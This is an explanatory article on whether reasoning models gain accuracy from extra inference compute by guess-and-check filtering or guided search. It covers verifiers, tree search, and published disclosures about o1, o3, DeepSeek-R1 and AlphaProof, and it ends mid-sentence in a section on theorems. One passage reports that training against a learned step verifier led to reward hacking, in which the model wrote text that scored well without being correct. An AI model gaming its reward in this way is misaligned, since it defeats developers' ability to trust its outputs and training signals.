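# Guess-and-check or guided search: how reasoning models gain accuracy from extra inference compute

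## The two explanations and how they differ

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers usually make one by reinforcement learning, in which the model works through many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. These models get more questions right when they can use more computation on each one. Researchers call this inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

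Two explanations have been proposed for why extra inference compute makes reasoning models more accurate. The first is filtering, or guess-and-check, in which the model makes more attempts and a check selects a good one. The second is guided search, in which partial solutions are evaluated and the evaluations determine what the model tries next. The two explanations imply very different compute requirements on hard problems. Filtering works only when a whole solution comes out right by luck, so the compute required multiplies with each additional step in the solution. A search that catches errors early can, in principle, get the steps right one at a time, so each step adds to the compute instead of multiplying it.

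The debate began with a plot in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its first reasoning model, o1. The plot shows o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, against inference compute on a logarithmic axis. The points rise in a nearly straight line, so each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of percentage points. Both explanations are meant to account for this trend, though it does not hold for every model. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* that longer chains of thought do not consistently raise accuracy in openly released models of the same type.

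### Attempts, verifiers and search procedures

An attempt is one complete try at a problem, and the pass rate p is the probability that a single attempt at a given problem is correct. If k attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@20 of 64% and a pass@100 of over 99%.

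Those figures only measure whether any attempt is correct. To return a correct attempt, the system needs a verifier, which is anything that scores work for correctness, such as a unit test, a proof checker, a second trained model, or the reasoning model itself. An outcome verifier scores only finished attempts, while a step verifier scores unfinished ones. A step verifier that is a trained model is usually called a process reward model.

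Best-of-N, the simplest use of an outcome verifier, draws N attempts and returns the one with the highest score. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer without using a verifier. It can fail even when pass@k is high. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the number of attempts grows, the majority vote converges on the wrong answer even though pass@k approaches 100%. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples.

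Beam search selects among unfinished attempts. At each step, the system samples several possible next steps, a step verifier scores the resulting partial solutions, and the system continues only the best few. Without a step verifier, the system can estimate a partial solution's score through roll-outs, in which the model finishes the solution many times and the system counts how often an outcome verifier accepts the result.

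Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the board-game program AlphaZero, also uses results from finished attempts to decide where to work next. It keeps a tree whose branches are partial solutions. In each round it walks down the tree to a promising leaf, adds a possible next step, plays the attempt out to the end, and then updates the counts of visits and successes on every branch it passed through. A common rule picks the branch with the highest value of

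w/N + α·√(ln N_parent / N),

where N is the number of visits to the branch, w the number of successes among them, N_parent the number of visits to the point where the branch starts, and α a constant. The w/N term favours branches that have done well. The square root favours branches with few visits, so an unlucky early result does not rule a branch out for good.

### Where the contrast comes from

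When o1 appeared, OpenAI said little about how it worked. In their late 2024 lecture *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter reviewed the public literature and identified four possible explanations.

In guess and check, the simplest explanation, the developer samples many chains of thought, checks which ones reach a correct answer, and trains the model on those. Rush and Ritter credited it with simplicity and a record of good results, but they saw no evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself, and they considered it an inefficient form of search. Under process rewards, a step verifier helps steer the chains as the model writes them, and the developer again trains the model on the successful ones. Rush and Ritter doubted whether the generator and the verifier guiding it could be merged into one stream of text.

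A more elaborate possible explanation is training modeled on AlphaZero. A full tree search produces solutions, an automatic check labels the outcomes, and the developer trains both the generator and its guide on the results, then repeats the process. This approach has the most famous precedent, but it takes a lot of compute because the system has to keep many unfinished branches open. In another approach, learning to correct, the developer starts from a failed chain of reasoning, looks for a continuation that repairs it, and trains the model on the whole sequence, including the mistake. A related method writes out the record of a tree search, including dead ends, as one linear text and trains a model to produce similar texts. One risk is that the model learns to ignore the bad part and imitate only the good one.

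All four suspects include a verifier, but its job differs: it can filter finished chains, evaluate unfinished ones, guide the sampling, or help combine several chains into one. The suspects are mostly hypotheses about training. The AlphaZero suspect, for instance, describes how a developer might have produced o1, but leaves open whether the finished model does anything like a tree search when a user asks it a question.

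Three questions need separate answers. The first is what a program around the model does, if there is one. It may draw 64 samples and take a vote, or run a beam search; such methods are external. The second is what happens inside one chain of thought, where the model may propose an answer, test it, drop it and try another; such behaviour is in-chain. The third is how the developer trained the model.

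Developers can use either guess and check or search in training, and with either method the trained model may or may not search when it answers. For example, a developer may use pure guess and check, keeping only the chains that end in a correct answer. If those chains often contain a passage that identifies an error and backtracks, the trained model will write more of those passages, so it will search even though the training method only filtered. Conversely, a developer may use a compute-heavy tree search to find good solutions and train the model on the clean solutions alone, so that the model then writes solutions directly. Rush and Ritter assumed that o1 was a single language model writing one coherent chain. If that is right, the finished product used no external search, whatever happened in training.

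### One test for telling them apart

Filtering and guided search differ on a single point: whether a judgment about unfinished or failed work changes what the model generates next.

Under filtering, the system draws each attempt independently from the same distribution p(z | x), where x is the question and z is the generated text. The verdicts on earlier attempts affect which attempt the system returns and perhaps when it stops drawing, but not what the next attempt contains. Under guided search, the model draws the next piece of text from p(z | x, h), where h is the earlier work the system has kept, along with any verdicts on it. A different verdict would change h and therefore what the model writes next.

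Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that turning best-of-N into search takes two operations, which together are enough to build any tree search. One is ending an attempt that has gone wrong before it reaches an answer, and the other is returning to an earlier state that looked promising. They hold that tree search is more efficient than parallel sampling but adds no fundamentally new capability, since enough independent attempts would eventually find the same solutions. They cite a result on the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 out of four numbers, in which a tree search was nearly four times as efficient as parallel sampling.

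A third possibility is serial computation, in which a longer chain carries out more steps of a single calculation without choosing among alternatives. A language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) by one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits the depth of the calculation it can do in that pass. Writing down an intermediate result and reading it back in the next pass removes that limit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites an idealised theoretical result that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can simulate any computation of t steps if it is allowed to write t intermediate tokens.

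An example from Xiang and colleagues, which they use to make a broader point, shows that extra compute can improve an answer without filtering or guided search. Asked for the value of (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π, GPT-4o and Claude models of the time always failed when they had to answer immediately. The expression simplifies to 1, which a chain of thought can reach in a few lines by factorising, cancelling and subtracting.

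Nwadike and colleagues define search as a process in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on intermediate states. That definition includes Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. For 252 and 105, the method divides 252 by 105 to get a remainder of 42, then divides 105 by 42 to get a remainder of 21, and stops because 21 divides 42 exactly. Each remainder determines whether to continue and what to divide next. But no step is a proposal that might have to be withdrawn, so by the test above the method is serial computation. Guided search requires a way to judge how the work is going and an alternative to try if it is going badly.

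### Cases that look like both

Majority vote is filtering. The attempts don't affect one another, and agreement among them replaces a verifier. Beam search is guided search because the scores of partial solutions determine which ones the model continues. If the attempts are scored only once they are all complete, the same method becomes best-of-N.

A chain that tries five answers in turn could be filtering or doing guided search. Suppose the task is to find the whole number whose cube is 12,167. One chain might filter by testing numbers in no particular order and rejecting each wrong one. This has a small advantage over independent samples because a model that can read its earlier tries need not repeat them, which saves about half the work on average if all candidates are equally likely. Another chain might test 20 and find that its cube, 8,000, is too small, then test 25 and find that its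 cube, 15,625, is too large, and reach 23 soon after. This is guided search because each failure narrows the range for the next try, even though every try was a complete answer and no partial answers were scored.

The same type of verifier can therefore be used for either guess-and-check or guided search. A program can run unit tests on finished code and discard whatever fails, or it can return the error message to the model and ask for a repair. Both methods run the same tests at the same stage, but only the repair loop is guided search. Monte Carlo tree search can likewise guide a search through unfinished work using only verdicts on finished roll-outs.

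Phrases such as "wait, let me check" are the most common hard case in reasoning transcripts, and also the hardest to classify. Text in which a model re-examines its own work is called reflection. The phrase alone doesn't show which explanation applies, if either does. The model may redo a calculation, find an error in the fourth line, and resume from the third, which is backtracking, a form of guided search. It may test a finished answer, reject it, and start over without using what went wrong, which is filtering. Or the check may have no effect, and the model may repeat what it had and continue exactly as it would have anyway. Telling these apart requires knowing what the model would have written if the check had come out differently, but a single transcript contains only one of the two continuations.

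### A problem with ten steps

The two explanations can imply very different amounts of compute. Suppose a solution has D steps, the model picks the right move at each step with probability 1/2, and only one path is correct. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a procedure that checks only complete strings needs 2^D·D calls to the model on average, while one that checks every step needs 2D. For a ten-step solution, that is 10,240 calls compared with 20.

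| When the check runs | What happens on an error | Average number of steps written |
|---|---|---|
| After step 10 only | Start again from step 1 | 10,240 |
| After every step | Start again from step 1 | 2,046 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | Redo the last five steps | 320 |
| After every step | Redo the last step | 20 |
| After every step, but the check accepts 20% of bad steps | Redo the last step if the check rejects it; start again if a perfect final check fails | about 103 |

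Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. With a check only at the end, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the model needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. With a halfway check that keeps a correct first half, each five-step half comes out right once in 32 tries on average. Each half then takes 160 steps, and the whole problem takes 320. With a check after every step, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 20 steps in all.

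In the row with 2,046 steps, the system checks its work as accurately and as often as in the row with 20, but it discards the whole attempt when it finds an error. Stopping bad attempts early reduces the number of steps by a factor of five, and keeping the good part of an attempt reduces it by another factor of a hundred. Early stopping technically counts as guided search under the test, because a judgment about unfinished work cuts that work short, but the number of steps it takes is much closer to that of filtering.

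Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the step check looks at one step at a time, always accepts a good step, and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability 0.2. If half the steps the model proposes are good, the check accepts 60% of all proposed steps: the good half, plus a tenth that are bad. An accepted step is therefore right with probability 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, and all ten are right with probability (5/6)^10, about 16%. Each accepted step takes 1/0.6 draws on average, so a run takes 16.7 draws. If the model restarts whenever a perfect final check rejects a run, it needs 6.2 runs on average, or about 103 draws, to succeed.

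For any rate e of wrongly accepted bad steps, the same reasoning gives an average of 20·(1 + e)^9 steps. The average is 20 steps when e = 0. When e = 1, the check accepts everything, which is equivalent to having no step check, and the average rises to 10,240. Filtering and guided search are therefore two ends of a scale in the number of steps they need, with no sharp boundary between them. A procedure's position on that scale depends on how early it catches errors and how much sound work it keeps.

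These errors do more harm on longer problems. On a problem with a hundred such steps, the check that passes 20% of bad steps yields a correct run about once in 83 million. Rejecting good steps does much less harm. A check that rejects a fifth of the good steps and all of the bad ones only requires drawing more steps, 25 instead of 20, as long as it does not reject the same good step every time.

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse this growth of small errors over long generations in a more general setting, where the verifier estimates how well a partial text is likely to turn out. In one of their examples, the verifier is perfectly accurate but a step late, so its score ignores the latest step. A procedure that only moves forward then does no better than unguided sampling, because all the options have the same score when it chooses between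 them. But the late score shows whether the previous step was a mistake, and a procedure that can go back can use that information. Their algorithm therefore adds or erases steps at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They prove that for a broad class of verifier errors, its output does not get worse as the text gets longer. Botta and colleagues found that a simpler version helps in practice. When a trained verifier rejects the text, their method erases the last few tokens and rewrites them with the model's most probable choices.

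The figure of 20 steps assumes a perfect step verifier, which accepts a partial solution exactly when some continuation of it would be correct. With such a verifier, testing both options at each of the ten steps finds the solution in 20 checks, even if the model has no skill. As Rohatgi and colleagues note, exact scores like these typically take too much computation, so developers train a model to approximate them from roll-outs, which also takes compute. The gap between 10,240 and 20 is therefore an upper limit on what guidance can save in this problem. How much a real system saves depends on how well it judges partial solutions, and a reasoning model that checks itself inside its own chain has to make those judgments too.

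### Why the accuracy curve cannot decide

The o1 plot alone does not identify the mechanism. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that the compute needed for each further percentage point grows exponentially. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) calls this the characteristic signature of brute force, but adds that refined methods sometimes require exponentially more compute too.

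Pure filtering does produce such curves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compared the o1 plot with an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Greenblatt had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write up to 2,048 programs per puzzle and tested each program on the puzzle's worked examples. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of programs, as it had for o1.

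The formula for pass@k explains why, though not immediately, because for a single problem it doesn't give a long straight line. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, the chance of success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and practically 100% after 10,000, so nearly the whole rise happens within about a twentyfold increase in attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on 128 mathematics problems with the Pythia family of small models. They found the fast, exponential improvement on each problem that the formula predicts, but the average over all the problems improved slowly.

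The difference comes from the spread of pass rates across a benchmark. Easy problems are solved within the first few attempts, so later gains have to come from harder and harder ones. Suppose pass rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one in ten thousand and one. Then the average success rate is 11% with one attempt, 32% with ten, 56% with a hundred, 80% with a thousand and 98% with ten thousand. Through most of that range, each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 20 and 25 points, so plotting the success rate against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis gives an almost straight line.

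Other spreads of difficulty give somewhat different curves. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average success rate follows a power law in k, with its negative logarithm shrinking like k^(−b), if the density of problems near a pass rate of zero behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gets a power law from Beta distributions of difficulty, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives it for any distribution with the same behaviour near zero. A power law is not a straight line on the o1 plot's axes, but its middle part can be hard to distinguish from one by eye.

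Guided search can produce the same pattern. Xiang and colleagues reproduce board-game results from a program that used Monte Carlo tree search with trees of 1 to 512 positions. Playing strength rose smoothly with tree size, along an S-shaped curve whose middle looks straight. Serial computation can also produce this pattern. If the problems on a test need between 100 and 100,000 tokens of calculation, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the permitted length makes another third of them solvable.

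In each of these cases, the shape of the curve depends as much on how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark as on the method. For problems like the ten-step example, filtering needs roughly twice as much compute for each added step, so if a test has equal numbers of problems at every length, accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. With perfect guidance, compute grows only in proportion to length, so a straight line requires lengths that range over orders of magnitude. Someone who knew the lengths could infer the method from the curve, but for a real exam nobody knows the lengths or what would count as a step.

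The slope and ceiling of such a plot would be more informative. Forethought suggests checking whether the slope is steeper or the ceiling higher than with plain repeated sampling. Its example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game program skip branches that cannot affect its choice of move. The compute required still grows exponentially, but the exponent is halved, so the slope on a logarithmic axis doubles. Detecting such a difference requires plotting the reasoning model and a repeated-sampling baseline on the same axis, over the same range of compute. The o1 plot has no baseline and no numbers on its compute axis. Without evidence from the plot, Forethought guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it probably would not have taken so long to develop.

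## What developers have disclosed about their systems

Developers know whether their products run a search program around the model, while outsiders can only try to infer this from accuracy curves. Developers have partly disclosed it in announcements, technical reports and remarks by their staff, and outsiders can check some of these disclosures better than others. OpenAI keeps secret o1's chains of thought and its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 models, so anyone can run them and see whether they need a search program.

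### OpenAI's account of o1

OpenAI wrote in its September 2024 announcement that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. Switching approaches in this way is guided search. But OpenAI did not report how often o1 does this or how much accuracy it adds, and companies write launch announcements partly to sell the product.

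Three of the o1 researchers described its development on a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*. Brown recalled long discussions about how to make a model backtrack and notice its own errors. When the team tried letting the model think for longer, as a baseline, these abilities appeared "almost emergently". Lightman had doubted that a model that predicts one token after another would ever backtrack. He changed his mind after reading chains of thought in which the model got stuck, wrote that something was wrong, and went back to look for a better approach. The model also beat the specialised mathematics systems the team had built earlier.

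If OpenAI's account is right, nobody wrote a backtracking routine for o1. The account leaves open what the training rewarded, and a verifier that scored intermediate steps during training could also have produced backtracking.

The scores in the announcement show that a simple form of filtering, majority voting over GPT-4o's answers, cannot account for o1's accuracy. A majority vote among 64 samples raised GPT-4o's AIME accuracy only from 9% to 13%, while o1 reached 74% with a single sample. A good verifier might have picked correct answers that the vote missed, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's pass@64, which would have shown how often at least one of the 64 samples was correct.

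### Two readings of the same disclosures

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, first concluded that o1 searches at inference and later argued that it does not. In his Interconnects post *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, written soon after the release, he inferred that o1 generates several candidates for each reasoning step and rates them. One reason was that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview. Anthropic charged similar prices for its large Claude 3 Opus model, but Lambert thought o1 was no bigger than GPT-4o. He guessed that the higher price covered candidate steps that users never saw.

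Lambert's other main reason was OpenAI's plot of accuracy against inference compute, which seemed to require a way to set the amount of compute, such as changing the number of candidates per step. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete, since one model could both write the steps and rate them. The price argument is weak, because a company can charge far more than its costs. The plot looked like better evidence until Lambert found another way to produce it.

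By December he was arguing the opposite. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he described how OpenAI could have built o1 as a single model writing one long chain, with no search program at inference and no rewards for individual steps in training. That leaves two of the four hypotheses in Rush and Ritter's lecture, "guess and check" and "learning to correct". He supposed that when a chain ended in a wrong answer, OpenAI had another language model find the error and write a new next step for o1 to continue from. He had some evidence from Tülu 3, a model his team had trained with rewards for correct final answers only. When they let the training run longer than was useful, the model began to write "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain.

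Lambert suggested sampling many answers to each question from the ordinary model, grouping them by the number of tokens used, and plotting each group's accuracy. With enough samples per question, he said, this could produce a curve like OpenAI's without a setting for how long the model reasons. The number of samples matters because models tend to write more on hard questions. If the groups mix easy and hard questions in different proportions, the curve can slope downward even when extra length helps on every question. When ARC Prize tested the released version of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, answers that came back sooner were right more often, and wrong answers tended to be longer (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025).

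Even a rising curve of this kind would show only that the chains that happened to be longer were right more often, not that making a model write more makes it more accurate. OpenAI has not explained how it set the compute for the o1 plot, so the plot does not establish that o1 had an adjustable compute setting, let alone what that setting controlled.

### DeepSeek and Kimi did without step verifiers

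In January 2025, DeepSeek published a recipe close to the one in Lambert's second reading. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of two models, of which R1-Zero is the simpler. For each question, DeepSeek sampled 16 chains from the model and rewarded each one for a correct final answer and for following the required format. The training algorithm then compared each chain with the others in its group:

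A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the chain's reward and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If four of the 16 chains are right, and all follow the format, each correct chain gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The whole chain shares that value, so a bad step in a successful chain gets the same encouragement as a good one.

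During training, R1-Zero's single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew steadily longer. The chains began to include checks of earlier work and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. The training was guess and check, but it produced chains that at least look like guided search. A majority vote across chains raised accuracy further, to 86.7%, so selecting among chains still helped in addition to the reasoning within each one.

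R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning before applying reinforcement learning. Some of R1's reflective phrases may therefore come from those examples rather than from reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek tried step verifiers and Monte Carlo tree search early in the project and abandoned both. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), its researchers found it hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also found that using a trained model as the step verifier leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to write text that scores well without being right. Countering this requires retraining the verifier repeatedly.

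Tree search ran into different problems. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, and when DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each branch, the model tended to get stuck on poor solutions. The search also needs a value model to estimate how promising a partial text is, and DeepSeek could not train one good enough for the main model to keep improving through rounds of search. These problems mainly concern using the methods in large-scale training. Guidance can still help at inference, where tree search beat parallel sampling on the Game of 24.

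Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published a paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month. The company too reported strong results from reinforcement learning on long chains of thought without Monte Carlo tree search, value models or process reward models.

R1-Zero's single-sample score on the AIME is slightly above the 74% OpenAI reported for o1. A developer can therefore reach o1's level on that exam without an external search program, and others can check this because DeepSeek released the model's weights. OpenAI may still have used a different method.

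### The thousand samples of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test a preview of o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. The last column is the total tokens divided by the number of samples.

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
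|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | about 56,000 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | about 56,000 |

The average sample was the same length in both settings, so the extra compute went into more samples, and combining more of them produced the 12-point gain. Time per puzzle rose only about tenfold while tokens rose 170-fold, which suggests that most of the samples ran in parallel. On the 400 public puzzles, tokens per sample fell from about 46,000 to 23,000, so the extra compute did not produce longer chains there either.

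Dollar cost is a less reliable measure of the compute used in these runs than token count, because it depends on an assumed price. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the public puzzles at six samples each. ARC Prize later repriced the same run at $66,772.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, conjectured from these results that o3 uses guided search, with an evaluator model directing it through possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches through moves. He thought a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths and backtrack from many of them. He said this was speculation.

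Lambert replied the same day in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024). He divided the tokens among the 1,024 samples and got about 55,000 for each, a plausible length for one ordinary chain of thought, so the total could be explained without a tree search. He thought the system had probably taken a majority vote, but his evidence was indirect. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, returns the most common answer from several parallel responses.

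Choosing the most common answer by vote could explain the gain. Suppose the right answer to a puzzle comes up in 30% of samples and no wrong answer comes up in more than 10%. With six samples, the right answer often ties with or loses to a wrong one, but with 1,024 it almost always wins. But ARC Prize did not state how the final answer was chosen from the samples, and a learned scoring function like the one OpenAI had used for o1 on the AIME could have produced a similar improvement.

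OpenAI's staff did not answer Chollet directly, but *o3 oh my* quotes a statement that Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote at the announcement. He said that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 came from scaling up that training. This is hard to reconcile with a separate evaluator steering a tree search. It is compatible with a program that runs the model 1,024 times and counts the answers, because he was describing the model, not the test setup.

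OpenAI told ARC Prize that the version of o3 released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, with less inference compute available. It scored 53% on the same unpublished puzzles at its medium setting. The drop cannot be attributed to fewer samples alone, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize thought o3 might be using an advanced sampling technique, but again had no information from OpenAI to confirm it.

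### Selecting programs at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI's most detailed disclosure about inference concerns the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-designed selection program around it. Each contest problem has subtasks that earn separate points. For each subtask, the system:

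- sampled 10,000 solutions from the model;
- had the model write generators for test inputs, and kept 256 inputs that passed most of a set of validity checks;
- ran every solution on those inputs and grouped the solutions that gave identical outputs;
- ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failed tests;
- submitted solutions from the best groups, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem.

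The external part of this system is filtering. When a submission solved an easy subtask, the system used it to discard solutions to harder subtasks that gave different outputs on the same inputs. That success changed which programs the system submitted, but the model did not write new programs in response.

The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 randomly chosen submissions. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The samples therefore included many good solutions that the selection program did not select.

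OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with a much simpler procedure. It drew 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most inference compute. This scored 396 points. OpenAI concluded that strategies o3 had learned in training made the hand-designed selection unnecessary. In one such strategy, o3 writes a slow program that is easy to get right and compares its output with that of the fast program it intends to submit. OpenAI also reported that o3 revises its approach after such tests, which would make this strategy in-chain guided search.

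The comparison does not show how much that behaviour contributed. The o3 system still filtered 1,024 attempts down to 50, and OpenAI did not publish the score for 50 chosen at random. The underlying model had also received more training, so its first solutions may have been better.

Getting more solutions from more attempts, as in the rise from 213 to 362 points, is consistent with both guess-and-check and guided search within each attempt. For a given number of attempts, pass@k depends only on the pass rate p, whether a chain reaches a correct program by guessing, by careful search or by one long calculation. Even a chain that searches well can start from a bad idea and fail, and a second chain with a different start can then help. Results pooled from many attempts therefore measure how much success still varies by chance from chain to chain, but they can't be used to determine how each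 chain works.

Other developers have since published comparable systems in more detail. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) noted in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* that companies claiming gold-level results often kept their methods secret. Their system, developed at NVIDIA, also generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits from each in turn. It reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A newer system, described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), adds iterative refinement at inference through a procedure called GenCorrect. This may bring it closer to guided search.

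### Parallel modes and formal proof search

Several companies have also built parallel attempts into products or published scores that depend on them. Google released Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 2.5 model, in August 2025 and said it generates many ideas in parallel and can revise or combine them before answering. Choosing among finished ideas would be filtering and revising one idea in light of another would be guided search, but Google did not disclose how much Deep Think does of each. OpenAI said in the same month that GPT-5 pro uses parallel compute at inference, but did not explain how the parallel results become one answer.

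Anthropic described how it obtained the high-compute scores it published for its Claude 4 models in May 2025. On a software-repair benchmark, it sampled several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and had a scoring model choose among the rest. This method filters completed attempts, but the model could still run code and respond to errors within each one.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has disclosed that AlphaProof uses external guided search. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. At each point in a proof, a trained network proposes possible next steps, and Lean either rejects a step or returns what remains to be proved. The network also estimates how hard the remainder will be, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's uses those estimates to choose which branch to extend. At the 2024 International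 Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, which people had first translated into Lean. Some of the solutions took days of computation.

AlphaProof uses Lean to check exactly whether each step is valid, but it can only estimate whether a valid step brings it closer to a proof. A reasoning model working in ordinary language has no exact check even on correctness, unless it can run code or use some other tool, so it has to estimate both correctness and progress itself.

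### What a single chain leaves open

OpenAI's staff have said that o1 is one model writing one chain of thought. If so, no external program chooses among its partial solutions, but the chain can still contain either a guided search or a series of guesses made without using earlier failures.

The researchers who watched backtracking emerge in o1 could read its chains of thought, but users get only a summary written by the model. OpenAI attributed this decision to user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model's unaltered thoughts for signs of manipulation. Brown compared it to keeping a model's weights private. The summary is poor evidence for studying search because it may leave out failed attempts and the point the model returned to. Researchers outside the company can read the full chains of open models such as R1, but they cannot be sure that o1 and o3 reason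 in the same way.

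## Theorems on when one long chain beats many independent attempts

Even a full disclosure from a developer would describe only one system. To learn how much one long chain can gain over independent attempts in general, researchers have proved theorems about simplified models of reasoning. Most of these theorems compare how fast the required computation grows with the problem's size n. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n², which is 400 at n = 20 and 1,600 at n = 40. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, reaches about a million at n = 20 and a trillion at n = 40. If a task takes exponential computation with independent attempts but polynomial computation with one long chain, no realistic number of extra attempts makes up the difference.

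### Following a path through a graph

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, looked for such a gap in a task called graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points (vertices), with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. In their version, the graph has two separate pieces with the same shape, one containing a starting vertex s and a target, and the other containing a second target. The model receives a randomly ordered list of edges, with the vertices numbered at random, and has to say which target can be reached from s. A blind guess is right half the time. A path from s to the correct target proves the answer.

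Mirtaheri and colleagues first compare one long chain with many very short ones. On a graph with n vertices, a transformer can always find the answer with a single chain of polynomial length by writing out a breadth-first search, which lists the vertices one edge away from s, then those two edges away, and so on. The alternative is a majority vote over polynomially many independent chains, each no longer than some constant number of tokens. They prove that there are arbitrarily large graphs on which this vote is right with a probability barely above one half.

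The proof treats the short chains and the vote over them as one shallow circuit. Earlier work had shown that a fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, can closely approximate one pass through a transformer. A constant number of passes in a row still gives a circuit of fixed depth, and the vote adds only one more majority gate. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ does not contain all of L, the class of problems solvable with very little working memory. Connectivity is one of the hardest problems in L, so if short chains could solve it by voting, that belief would be false.

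The theorem has little bearing on practical systems, because developers sample chains of thousands of tokens in parallel. To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with an abstraction in which an algorithm can learn about the graph only by querying the neighbours of one vertex at a time, and the length of the chain limits the number of queries. They have some evidence that transformers face a similar restriction, but no proof.

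With this abstraction, they analyse a graph made of two separate paths with L vertices each. An algorithm that starts at s and walks to the other end needs at most L − 1 questions. An algorithm that asks at most (L − 2)/2 questions is right exactly half the time, because there is always a place along the route where it has inspected neither path. Swapping the two paths' far ends there would change the right answer without changing anything the algorithm had seen.

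### The cost of a slightly shorter chain

A chain shorter than the path obviously cannot follow the path to its end. Mirtaheri and colleagues therefore designed bridge graphs, on which chains fail even when they are longer than the shortest path. A bridge graph is a row of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and the other of length 2l, and they look the same until the algorithm has gone l steps along one of them. The shortest path from start to finish has length l·d. If the algorithm can only query vertices it has already discovered, then for any δ between 0 and 1:

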